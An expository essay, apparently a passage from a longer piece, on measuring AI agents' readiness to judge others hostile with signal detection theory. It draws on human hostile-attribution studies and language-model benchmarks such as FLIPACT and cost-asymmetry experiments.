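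People's curves behave as this model predicts when only the criterion changes. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment in which observers judged whether the middle of three blobs lay above or below the line through the other two. Answering "up" whenever they were unsure shifted the whole curve sideways, with no detectable change in slope.

A shallow slope may reflect a general weakness in handling uncertain evidence rather than anything specific to hostility. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model in its sample changed its beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires, although larger models followed the rule more closely. The cause remains unclear. A tester can check for a general weakness by giving the agent the same numbers in a neutral setting, such as a working machine that fails in 10% of trials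 and a broken one that fails in 60%. If the agent has a slope of 0.3 there too, it probably handles uncertain evidence badly whatever the subject. If τ is negative only in the version with partners, the agent is readier to infer hostility than to infer a fault.

### Enough cases in the middle

The choice of cases determines how precisely a tester can locate an agent's cutoff, τ. Mahadew and Shock analyse a game in which a hostile partner means to defect in every round and cooperates only because of noise. With 10% noise, two defections in five rounds give a score of −2.2 and three give +2.2. About 92% of partners, whether harmless or hostile, produce scores further from zero. An agent with a firm cutoff would give the same answers whether τ was −2 or +2, because no score falls between them, so such a game could hardly measure τ.

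In their figures, the cutoff matters little when the evidence is this clear. At noise levels of 5%, 10% and 15%, the prior probability that a partner would stay cooperative for five rounds was 79%, 61% and 26%, but a player reasoning by Bayes' rule should have forgiven exactly two defections at all three levels.

The game with rates of 10% and 60% is better for this purpose, because about 40% of harmless partners and 31% of hostile ones defect once or twice. Varying the number of rounds produces scores between the ones for those two outcomes, such as +0.17 for one defection in three rounds and −0.64 for one in four.

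The tester also needs many different cases at each score. A language model that always picks its most likely answer will give the same answer each time it sees the same case, so a hundred repetitions provide no more information than one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* by making many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details. In a game, a tester could change the partners' names and the description of the payoffs. Changing the timing of the defections is riskier, since an agent might reasonably infer more from a defection in the last round.

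One result from Kumaran and colleagues is a clear case of a shifted crossing point. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model that accepts images, judged which of two circles was larger. When the circles were the same size, it chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time, according to the fitted curve. Its choices still closely followed the difference in size, so it could detect the difference but was biased against choosing the lower circle.

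Extreme cases are useful for another reason. Some agents make mistakes however strong the evidence is, perhaps because they lose track of the record or avoid accusing anyone. The logistic curve has to approach 0 and 1, so when a tester fits it to such an agent it comes out too flat, and the agent seems to have poor sensitivity. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* uses a curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling, which can be written as:

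P("hostile") = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × σ(a(x − τ))

The floor γ is the rate at which an agent accuses others when the evidence for innocence is overwhelming, and λ is the rate at which it acquits them when the evidence for hostility is overwhelming. Errors on the easiest cases in a test may be such lapses, but *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that low sensitivity or too narrow a range of cases can also cause them. Including a few partners that defect in every round would help to separate these explanations.

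### A graded test of 44 models

Dong and colleagues built a test of this kind, called FLIPACT, and ran it on 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It tests tool use and includes no hostile agents, so its results may not predict how readily a model suspects a rival. They do show how well graded evidence works for measuring language models.

Each of the 1,880 questions describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be a wise choice. A rule calculates the evidence score from how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal:

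x = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is how far the situation is from normal, and m is the change the tool makes. A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings the room to zero and scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps takes it to −5 and scores −3. The correct answer is "Yes" whenever the score is above zero.

Some of the questions come in matched groups of four, called quads, which pair each of two tools with each of two situations. For example, in a dangerously wet room the dehumidifier is the right choice and the humidifier is the wrong one, while the reverse is true in the other situation. All four questions require the same knowledge, so the model can't succeed by approving of humidifiers in general. A simple classifier given only the wording did no better than chance on new situations and tools.

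A hostility test could use the same design. In the quad below, the tester scripts a colleague that either follows its orders or secretly works against them.

| | Orders: publish the figures | Orders: keep the figures private |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague posts the figures | Harmless | Hostile |
| Colleague withholds the figures | Hostile | Harmless |

An agent that treats secrecy as a sign of malice would wrongly judge another agent hostile for withholding figures it had been ordered to keep private. An agent that says "hostile" too readily would raise false alarms about both withholding and sharing. The tester could vary how clearly the orders and actions conflict to get a graded score.

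Language models supplied information about what each tool does, so some scores are bound to be wrong. Dong and colleagues checked how much these errors mattered by altering the tools' strengths until 26% of the correct answers changed. The models' rankings on slope and crossing point stayed almost the same.

The slope varied as a measure of ability should. It generally rose with model size within families. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, though in Qwen3.5 it peaked at 9 billion. Across 18 models, the slope correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The correlation was close to zero on the fourth, which is about whether a task requires a tool.

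With step-by-step reasoning off, 18 of the 21 models with well-determined crossing points (τ) had positive, or conservative, values. A positive τ here means the model is less ready to approve an action, so the sign needs no conversion. Size alone did not determine the crossing point, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had values of +2.18 and −1.10. Turning reasoning on lowered τ by about one unit in four Qwen models, so a hostility test should use the reasoning setting the agent will have in deployment.

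### A step where the test expected a slope

The models' answers depended on the sign of the evidence but not on its size. The median rate of "Yes" answers was between 13% and 17% at the three negative scores, 40% at zero, and between 43% and 52% at the positive scores. No model reliably answered "Yes" more often at +3 than at +1.

Language models may still be able to weigh evidence despite this result. Whether a tool would help depends only on the sign, and the questions conveyed size only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously" and through the nature of the tool. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested on images did respond gradually. In the noisy game, the score measures evidence about a hidden fact, so an agent should be more certain after four defections than after two, but we don't yet know whether models would be.

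Flat stretches make τ harder to interpret. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is a point where only the fitted curve crosses 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign of τ and on how models rank. In tests of hostility judgments, it is safer to plot the raw percentages at each score before trusting a fitted curve, because a and τ would poorly describe an agent that accused half of all partners whether they had defected once or five times.

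FLIPACT also has few middling cases, and they are all of one kind. In the 231 questions with a score of zero, the tool works in the right direction but slightly overshoots. Models accepted these actions about as often as actions that helped. The results don't show whether the models have a misplaced boundary or disagree with the rule that a slight overshoot is unwise. Middling cases in a hostility test should therefore come from several sources, such as an ambiguous message, a mixed record and a conflict between the two.

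### Disliking the word "No", or the accusation

A model may prefer one answer word whatever the question means. Dong and colleagues looked for such an answer preference by also asking 16 of the models reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", for which "No" means that the model approves. If b is the strength of a preference for "No", it raises the crossing point under the normal wording and lowers it under the reversed one:

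normal τ = τ_d + b

reversed τ = τ_d − b

The average of the two crossing points is τ_d, the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference is b. Under the normal wording, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4-32B had almost identical crossing points, at +2.62 and +2.56. Under the reversed wordings, Qwen3-14B averaged +1.46, which gives a threshold of +2.04 and a small preference of 0.58. GLM-4-32B averaged −4.28, which gives a threshold of −0.86 and a preference of 3.42. Values beyond the ±3 range of the scores are only rough estimates. GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" to both questions, so its apparent caution came from a bias toward answering "No".

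Three Qwen3.5 models had the same preference. The other 12 of the 16 models stayed conservative after Dong and colleagues removed that preference, although the reversed questions gave mixed or unusable results for five of those 12.

*The length of a piece of string*, which adapts the method of Linares and colleagues, suggests a simple check for a test that asks both "Is this partner hostile?" and "Is this partner harmless?". For each wording, the tester plots the share of partners the agent judges hostile against the evidence score. The two curves coincide if the agent has no answer preference, and lie on opposite sides of zero if an answer preference is its only bias.

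*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a related method on questions about whether one invented person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances. It divided models' accuracy on questions whose answer was "Yes" by their accuracy on questions whose answer was "No". It then reversed the questions, which swapped the correct answers, and recalculated the ratio for the same two sets. If a preference for "Yes" is equally strong under both wordings, it multiplies the first ratio and divides the second by the same factor, so it cancels out of their geometric mean. The sum and difference above depend on the same assumption.

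Reversed wordings can mislead a researcher who uses the wrong baseline. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they leaned towards "No", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. He compared how often each model answered "No" with how often it chose the second of two options under a neutral wording. This was the wrong baseline for "Do you disagree?", because "No" then stood for the first option.

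Braun's counts allow a better comparison, with a model that answers by content alone. Such a model would say "Yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half its answers would be "Yes". Four of the five models said "Yes" 60–65% of the time, and GPT-4o said it 49% of the time. If anything, these models preferred "Yes". They may have seemed to prefer "No" because the neutral wording always listed the same option first, and models may favour the first option.

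### How far a crossing point carries

A model's crossing point on FLIPACT did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. The correlation was close to zero on two of the four others, weak on a third, and 0.51 on the fourth, where it fell to 0.21 without the three models with the lowest τ. One agent could therefore be suspicious in a bargaining game and trusting when it reviews a colleague's code, so a developer would have to test both. However, training that shifted a model's τ did shift its criterion in the same direction on other benchmarks, as a later section describes.

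An agent's measured bias also depends on which answers it can give. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the benchmark about when to call a tool. Its criterion was −1.15, strongly in favour of acting, when it judged a single statement, but +0.02 when it could choose between calling the tool, asking a question and declining. An agent that has to choose between "hostile" and "harmless" may likewise seem suspicious only because it can't ask the other agent what it meant.

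Even on a single test, τ and c measure different things. Suppose the average hostile case scores D units higher than the average harmless one, and the agent's reading of each score varies by s units. Then d' is about D/s. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint M to the crossing point, also divided by s. Dividing c by d' removes s and gives:

τ ≈ M + D × (c/d')

The formula fits FLIPACT closely. With a midpoint of −0.09 and a distance of 3.22, its values correlated with the fitted crossing points at 0.999. So τ depends on sensitivity as well as bias, and if two agents have the same c, the less sensitive one will have a more extreme τ.

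This matters when comparing an agent before and after training. Suppose an agent on a scale like FLIPACT's starts with a d' of 1.5, a c of −0.50 and a τ of −1.16, and training then halves its d'. The table shows three senses in which its criterion could have stayed the same.

| What stays the same when d' falls to 0.75 | New c | New τ |
|---|---|---|
| c, the bias in units of the agent's own noise | −0.50 | −2.24 |
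| τ, the cutoff on the evidence score | −0.25 | −1.16 |
| c × d', the weight given to base rates and costs | −1.00 | −4.38 |

A developer needs the change in d' to interpret either τ or c. From τ alone, they would report a large shift towards suspicion in the first row and none in the second. From c alone, they would report no change in the first row and a shift towards trust in the second.

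## What experiments with people found

Developers of AI agents can borrow methods from psychologists' research on people who see too much hostility. Most of this research concerns hostile attribution bias, a tendency to think that others mean harm when the evidence is unclear. Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, describe the usual account of how this bias leads to aggression. A person notices social cues, interprets the other person's intent, thinks of possible responses and chooses one. Someone who interprets an ambiguous act as hostile is more likely to get angry and retaliate.

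The word "bias" suggests a low criterion, but many of the experiments could not rule out poor sensitivity.

### Stories about ambiguous slights

The simplest method is to ask people about short stories. Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007), in *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*, began with 25 stories in which something unpleasant happens to the reader. They had 200 students rate each story from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional), then kept the five with the highest ratings, the five with the lowest and the five closest to the middle. In one story, teenagers at a mall start laughing as you walk past. You write down why they laughed, then rate whether they did it on purpose, how angry it would make you and how much you would blame them. The blame score is the average of the three ratings.

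Among 322 students, those with more paranoid beliefs gave higher blame scores. The correlation was .44 for the ambiguous stories, .29 for the accidents and .26 for the deliberate acts. Combs and colleagues therefore recommend the ambiguous stories for research on paranoia. But a tester who used only those stories could not tell a low criterion from poor sensitivity.

The table shows why by applying the psychometric function from the previous section to three hypothetical people. Teenagers usually laugh for reasons other than hostility, so the ambiguous stories have an evidence score of −1.

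| Share of stories judged hostile | Accident (−3) | Ambiguous (−1) | Deliberate (+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (a = 2, τ = 0) | under 1% | 12% | over 99% |
| Low criterion (a = 2, τ = −0.75) | 1% | 38% | over 99% |
| Poor sensitivity (a = 0.5, τ = 0) | 18% | 38% | 82% |

The second and third people seem equally suspicious of others when they judge the ambiguous stories. Only their answers to the clear stories show that the third person also treats obvious accidents as hostile and excuses some obvious attacks.

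The students' blame scores suggest a low criterion more than poor sensitivity. If the more paranoid students had been poor at telling accidents from deliberate acts, they would have blamed people less for the deliberate ones, but they blamed them more. This is weak evidence, though, because the blame score includes anger, and some people may choose high numbers on any scale.

Puzzo and colleagues used a newer test, in which 67 adults rated how well a hostile word, such as "inconsiderate", and a harmless one, such as "accidental", fitted each of 20 ambiguous sentences. Subtracting the harmless ratings from the hostile ones corrects for a tendency to give high ratings in general, but the main analyses used the hostile ratings alone. People who rated the hostile words higher reported more aggression. The test can't measure sensitivity, because every sentence was ambiguous.

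### Blended faces

Software can blend a photograph of an angry face with a fearful or happy one in any proportion, so a tester can vary how angry the face looks by degrees. In *In your face*, Wegrzyn, Westphal and Kissler (2017) blended fear and anger in 11 steps for each of 20 faces. They showed the blends to 30 men in a German prison for violent crimes, 15 in prison for child sexual abuse and 17 members of a local gym. The men had to call each face "angry" or "fearful".

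The violent offenders answered "angry" more often than either of the other groups. The differences did not vary reliably with the blend, so there was no sign of the crossing pattern that a flatter curve would produce. Violent offenders also had lower thresholds than gym members in the curves fitted to each man's answers, but only for male faces. However, a direct test found no clear effect of the face's sex on the group difference. In a separate task with full-strength expressions, all three groups did about equally well.

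This looks like a shift in the curve rather than a loss of sensitivity. But Wegrzyn and colleagues did not compare the slopes, and they excluded four violent offenders and one gym member whose answers were close to chance or produced an almost flat curve. They suspected that these men weren't cooperating, but accepted that some might have had real trouble recognising expressions. Excluding the flattest curves makes it harder to detect poor sensitivity in the group.

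A larger study found no clear shift. Kuin, Masthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Perceiving the evil eye*, tested 71 violent and 14 non-violent offenders in a Dutch prison, along with 32 prison employees. The faces ran from happy to angry in 15 steps, and each appeared for 150 milliseconds. The violent offenders chose "angry" slightly more often for faces near the middle of the range, but the three groups' response curves were almost the same and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15).

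Kuin and colleagues scored each man by counting his "happy" answers. This count picks up an overall shift towards one answer, but it can miss a poorer ability to tell the faces apart, because extra "angry" answers to happy faces cancel out extra "happy" answers to angry ones. Comparing violent and non-violent prisoners was also a weak test of the theory, since the two groups scored similarly on aggression questionnaires. Among the violent offenders, those who reported more hostility did tend to see more anger in the faces.

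Stein, Gehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, compared two theories of violence in 65 imprisoned violent offenders and 60 other men. One theory holds that violent people are bad at recognising fear and distress, which would normally restrain them. The other is the hostile attribution bias. In two experiments the men searched for the odd face out among eight, and the offenders were no worse than the other men with fearful faces. In another experiment, a neutral face slowly took on an expression, and both groups noticed anger when the expression was about equally strong.

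The groups differed only in the experiment with blends, and only when a face was half angry and half happy. Offenders called these faces angry more often than the other group did, by 0.44 standard deviations. For blends of anger and fear, the data were about 14 times as likely if ambiguity affected both groups in the same way as if it affected them differently.

Stein and colleagues conclude that the bias arises when people label an expression, after they have perceived it. Their evidence is weak. Noticing that a neutral face has changed is a different task from choosing between anger and happiness, and the half-and-half faces may have looked angrier to the offenders. Witt and colleagues showed with the Müller-Lyer illusion that such choices can't distinguish a bias in perception from a bias in labeling. The analysis could also have hidden a difference in slope, because it averaged mirror-image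 blends, such as 90% and 10% angry. A flatter curve means fewer "angry" answers to the first and more to the second, so the two changes could largely cancel out in the average.

The three studies differ on which pairs of emotions show the shift. Wegrzyn and colleagues found it for fear and anger, but Stein and colleagues found evidence against it for that pair. Stein and colleagues did find it for happiness and anger, but Kuin and colleagues found nothing clear there. Chance could explain much of this disagreement, because none of the studies had the roughly 80 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The studies also differed in how long the faces were shown and who the controls were. No study found a flatter curve among violent offenders, but none tested for one properly.

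### Counting hits and false alarms

In *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition* (2020), Eastwood, Penton-Voak and colleagues estimated sensitivity and bias separately. They tested 88 social drinkers, half of whom were prone to aggression, once after alcohol and once after a placebo. The drinkers saw faces with expressions of varying strength and chose one of six emotions for each. For anger, calling an angry face angry counted as a hit, and calling any other face angry counted as a false alarm.

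Alcohol made people worse at recognising sadness and fear, but it had no clear effect on sensitivity or bias for anger. The sensitivity score, A′, runs from .5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For anger, aggressive drinkers scored .90 after both alcohol and the placebo, while the others scored .91 after alcohol and .92 after the placebo. The bias score, B″, runs from −1 to +1, with negative values meaning a greater readiness to say "angry". It stayed between .82 and .84. There was weak evidence that aggressive drinkers were less sensitive to anger than the others, and no clear evidence that they were more biased towards seeing it.

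People had six answers to choose from, so they rarely gave any particular wrong one. The resulting low false-alarm rate pushes B″ towards +1, so a bias score above .8 does not mean that people were very reluctant to see anger. Eastwood and colleagues chose A′ and B″ because the evidence did not seem to follow bell curves, but by Wixted's argument, these scores also depend on assumptions about the curves.

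Eastwood and colleagues also distinguish anger, which is an emotion, from hostility, which is a negative attitude towards others. A disgusted face might seem hostile too. Studies of angry faces therefore measure something close to, but not the same as, judgments that others are hostile.

Martinez, Agostini and colleagues (2020), in *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, had 1,508 British adults rate how far they would trust ten computer-generated faces. Earlier raters had judged five of the faces trustworthy and five untrustworthy. They counted trusting a trustworthy face as a hit and left the usual minus sign out of the formula for the criterion. Each choice reverses the criterion's sign, so the two cancel out and a negative value still means a greater readiness to answer "untrustworthy".

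People with more paranoid beliefs had lower criteria (a correlation of −.20) and slightly lower sensitivity (−.10). This is the most direct evidence here that suspicious people differ more in criterion than in sensitivity. But both relationships are weak, and the comparison may understate the one with sensitivity. With only five faces of each kind, d' is an imprecise measure of sensitivity, which tends to weaken its correlations. Martinez and colleagues also discarded the neutral ratings, which were 39% of all answers, and lost 387 participants as a result. And because the faces weren't those of real people, "sensitivity" here means agreement with the earlier raters.

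### The decision to shoot

In the shooter task, which Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced in 2002, each case has a correct answer. A man appears in a street scene holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, and the participant has less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017, *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*). In Pleskac and colleagues' version, the Black and White men held guns equally often.

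Participants gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and lose 40 for failing to, a difference of 50. They gain 5 for sparing an unarmed man and lose 20 for shooting him, a difference of 25. A miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the optimal β is 0.5 and the criterion that earns the most points is below zero. This criterion is the same for both groups of men because race gives no information about who is armed. If a participant uses a different criterion for each group, at least one must be wrong, and the tester can show this without knowing the participant's sensitivity.

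Correll and colleagues found a lower criterion for Black men than for White men, meaning that participants were more ready to shoot Black men. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered version of the experiment in Germany on 208 police officers and 237 civilians, with Arab and White men as targets. The average criterion was lower for Arab men by 0.07 among the police and 0.06 among the civilians, with no reliable difference between the two samples.

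The criterion was close to zero for Arab men and above zero for White men, so a test with only Arab men would have found no bias. Participants also shot more of the armed Arab men than of the armed White men, but they did not clearly shoot more of the unarmed Arab men than of the unarmed White men. A lower criterion should increase both kinds of shot, so part of the effect may have come from greater sensitivity to guns held by Arab men. Stelter and colleagues analysed the criterion but not sensitivity (d').

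According to Stelter and colleagues, some earlier studies of police officers found the bias only in the first trials, others found none, and some found a bias in favour of Black men.

### A head start or distorted evidence

The shooter task also showed that signal detection theory can miss a racial bias because it doesn't take response times into account. When participants have 630 milliseconds to respond, the bias tends to appear in their errors. With 850 milliseconds, it tends to appear in their speed: they shoot armed Black men faster than armed White men, and take longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. A signal detection analysis missed the bias in speed in one of the four datasets that Pleskac and colleagues analysed. In another, they blurred the objects to make them harder to recognise, and the analysis wrongly attributed the effect of the blurring to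 the criterion.

They instead used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves up or down until it reaches a boundary for "shoot" or one for "don't shoot". Four quantities determine the result: where the total starts, how fast the evidence moves it on average (the drift rate), how far apart the boundaries are, and how much time is taken by other things, such as pressing the button.

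Bias can enter this process in two main ways. The total may start closer to "shoot", or the evidence may be distorted, so that the drift rate depends on the man's race as well as the object. The table compares them in a hypothetical example. The boundaries are at +1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, and the drift rate is +1 for a gun and −1 for a phone. The head start toward "shoot" is 0.4, and the distortion adds 0.55 to both drift rates.

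| | No bias | Head start | Distorted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .88 | .96 | .96 |
| False-alarm rate | .12 | .29 | .29 |
| Average time to shoot an armed man | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Average time to spare an unarmed man | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Average time to shoot an unarmed man | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The two biases produce the same hits and false alarms, and so the same d' and c. They differ in the speed of mistaken shots, which are fast with a head start and slow with distorted evidence.

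Gathering more evidence before acting would also reduce mistakes from the head start more than mistakes from distorted evidence. If both boundaries were twice as far away, so that people needed more evidence to act, the head start would lead them to shoot 4% of unarmed men by mistake, while distorted evidence would lead them to shoot 14%.

In one of their datasets, Pleskac and colleagues traced the effect of race to the evidence participants took from harmless objects, rather than from guns. A phone may have looked more like a gun in a Black man's hand, or participants may have seen the phone correctly and counted the man's race as further evidence of danger. Either would change the drift rate, so the result doesn't show which one happened.

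Applying the diffusion model to a language model would require an equivalent of response time. The number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces one by one) is a doubtful substitute. If the language model answers with a single word, the count is always the same. If it reasons in writing first, the count also depends on how wordy its training has made it, and it may reach an answer early and use the rest of the text to justify it. The diffusion model assumes that a decision ends when the evidence reaches a boundary, and a longer explanation does not necessarily mean that the evidence took longer to reach it.

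Asking for written reasoning can also change the bias under study, as it did in the tool-use test by Dong and colleagues. Before using token counts in place of response times, a tester would need to show that they behave similarly, for example that token counts fall as the evidence gets stronger. Clock time is no better, since it depends on hardware and server load.

### Using these methods on agents

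The shooter task is probably the best design to copy. A tester could show an agent the same set of messages twice, half of them hostile, attributing them once to its own company's agents and once to a competitor's. If the agent's criterion for calling a message hostile is lower for the competitor, the label alone has made it more suspicious. The tester would also need to tell the agent that the two groups are equally likely to be hostile, or it might reasonably expect more hostility from a competitor.

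A tester who varies the strength of the evidence in steps, as the studies of faces did, should compare slopes as well as thresholds and keep the flat curves in the analysis. The same formulas apply to AI agents without changes.

Agents also make it easier to collect enough data. Fitting a diffusion model to one person can take more than 2,000 trials in each condition, and few people will complete that many. A language model can judge thousands of different messages in a day. But it counts as one participant, and its results may not hold for another model or even for the same model with another prompt.

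We can't infer much about agents from the sizes of the human effects. The 0.44 reported by Stein and colleagues is relative to the variation among men, and language models may vary far more or far less. The proposed causes also don't apply to language models. Martinez and colleagues link mistrust to insecure relationships, and Wegrzyn and colleagues mention childhood abuse and the experience of prison. A language model might have learned suspicious habits from human writing, but only tests on the model could show that. Those tests should use new stories, because the model's training data may include the published ones, along with research describing which answers count as suspicious.

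## Changing the stakes while the evidence stays fixed

The shooter task and a payoff manipulation both keep the evidence the same, but the first changes who is holding the object and the second changes the stated penalty for a miss or a false alarm. An agent that judges the same messages under new penalties should be just as good at telling hostile ones from harmless ones, so c should change and d' should stay the same.

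The optimal criterion is ln(β)/d', so making a miss ten times as bad moves it by −ln(10)/d'. For Agent A, with a d' of 1.53, the shift is −1.5. If half of all messages are hostile and the two errors start out equally bad, A's optimal criterion falls from 0 to −1.5, and the corresponding false-alarm rate rises from 22% to 77%. Agent B's criterion should move about twice as far, because its d' is 0.78.

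A tester can repeat this at several cost ratios and plot the observed criterion against the optimal one. A straight line through the points has the form:

observed c = intercept + slope × optimal c

The slope measures how strongly the agent responds to the stakes. It is 1 if the agent responds fully and 0 if it ignores them. The intercept is the agent's criterion when a neutral criterion would be best, so it measures a standing bias. The table shows two hypothetical agents, each with a d' of 1.53, judging messages half of which are hostile.

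| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 | 10 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal c | +1.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Agent P (slope 1, intercept −0.5) | +1.00 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Agent Q (slope 0.2, intercept −0.5) | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.80 |

A test with equal costs could not tell P from Q. Agent P is too suspicious by the same amount whatever the stakes. Agent Q treats a tenfold change in costs as if it were a 1.6-fold change (10 to the power 0.2). It is much too suspicious when false alarms are the worse error, and not suspicious enough when misses are. (People's slopes also tend to be below 1.)

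Changing the costs shows only how the agent responds to costs. The intercept could still arise because the agent overestimates the base rate of hostility, for example, or misreads the messages.

### Risk described in words

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, ran an experiment close to this design. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The prompt either mentioned no risk or described a high risk in giving one of the two answers. Each condition had at least 10,000 trials.

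In this study, a negative c means a model is more inclined to give the second answer, so the sign needs no conversion if we treat the second answer as "hostile". The table shows how much higher c was when the second answer carried the risk than when the first did.

| | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Deleted "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.56 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
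| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

GPT-5's criterion moved in the predicted direction in every task, and the other two models' criteria did so in most comparisons. Across all three models, 25 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions showed a statistically significant shift in the predicted direction, although three of those shifts may have been too small to matter.

The prompts described the risk without numbers, so we can't calculate a slope or an optimum to compare these shifts with. We can still infer how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify them. In a companion experiment, all three models had a d' of about 3.2 on the first task. On that task, GPT-5 behaved as if the risky error were about 12 times as bad as the other one, Mistral as if it were 2.5 times as bad, and DeepSeek 1.3 times. The same description of risk can evidently affect different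 models very differently.

Sensitivity changed clearly in four of the 27 comparisons. The largest change, 41%, was in GPT-5's d' on the deleted-"the" task, between the prompt with no risk and the one with a high risk in the first answer. Servajean and Servajean repeated the affected comparisons with c divided by d' and found the same pattern of shifts.

Evidence curves of unequal width could produce some of this change. If s is the slope of the straightened ROC curve, each one-unit rise in c adds 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) to d'. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* compares three models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and settings, so confidence varied more among the correct answers than the incorrect ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.57 under ordinary settings. With that slope, a payoff manipulation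 that raised c by 1.5 would also raise d' by 0.8.

But unequal widths probably don't explain all of GPT-5's change. They would make d' differ most between the two high-risk prompts, where c differed most. Instead, d' differed by 37% between those prompts and by 41% between one of them and the prompt with no risk. The wording of the risk may also have changed how well GPT-5 did the task.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar mixture of success and limits in models' judgments about texts. Attempts to bias the answers acted mainly on the criterion, in cases where the criterion could move at all. (The section on training takes up how these models used a stated base rate.)

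### Costs given as numbers

Stating the stakes as numbers allows a stricter test, because the correct response can be calculated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) came close to plotting observed criteria against optimal ones. Smolin and Wilder told nine models that a miss was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A model that minimises expected loss should act whenever the probability that the condition in question is true exceeds 33%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. They used each model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case to estimate how strongly it believed that the condition was true, then found the level of belief at which the model was equally likely to act or not.

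Of the three models whose thresholds are reported, GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable, came closest to the instructed values, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also changed their thresholds when the same stakes appeared in a different form. For example, models often required a stronger belief to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action.

One of the three subjects was the game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work to eliminate the rest. The models read a transcript and decided whether to vote against a particular player. This was the closest any of these experiments came to a judgment of hostility, although it is known in advance from the rules that some players are enemies.

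In all of Smolin and Wilder's cost prompts, the miss was the worse error. A model that simply leaned towards acting whenever it saw a large number would have moved in the right direction. (Their prompts that stated a percentage threshold give some protection against this, because higher stakes there meant a smaller number.)

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four models read 768 patient records and rate each patient's risk of diabetes as high or low. The stated cost ratio ranged from 20:1 against misses to 20:1 against false alarms. Raising the cost of a miss should produce more "high" answers, and raising the cost of a false alarm should produce fewer. The answers changed correctly in both cases for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. More often, a larger number moved the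 answers in the same direction whichever error it applied to.

Those models dated from 2024, but some later ones have similar trouble. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open-weight models answer a question themselves or give up points to use an expert's answer. At the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer of the model's own. The models still used the expert on 21% to 94% of trials. Introducing a small deduction made four of the models use the expert more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

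A separate test points to part of the reason. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers almost perfectly, but when they had to combine accuracies and costs, they chose the better option on only 59–69% of trials. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly on 83% to nearly 100% of trials. A flat slope in a test of hostility could therefore come from poor arithmetic rather than suspicion. A tester can check for this by giving the agent a probability of hostility and the two costs, with no message to interpret.

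Models may also fail to adjust their choice of response when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer hard questions or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 91% when the penalty is 10. The models went on answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Scores improved when Wang and colleagues used code to apply the rule to that stated confidence, so the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but didn't act on it. However, most were small or inexpensive versions, and abstaining may be harder for a model to choose than one of two ordinary answers.

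### Probabilities that move with the stakes

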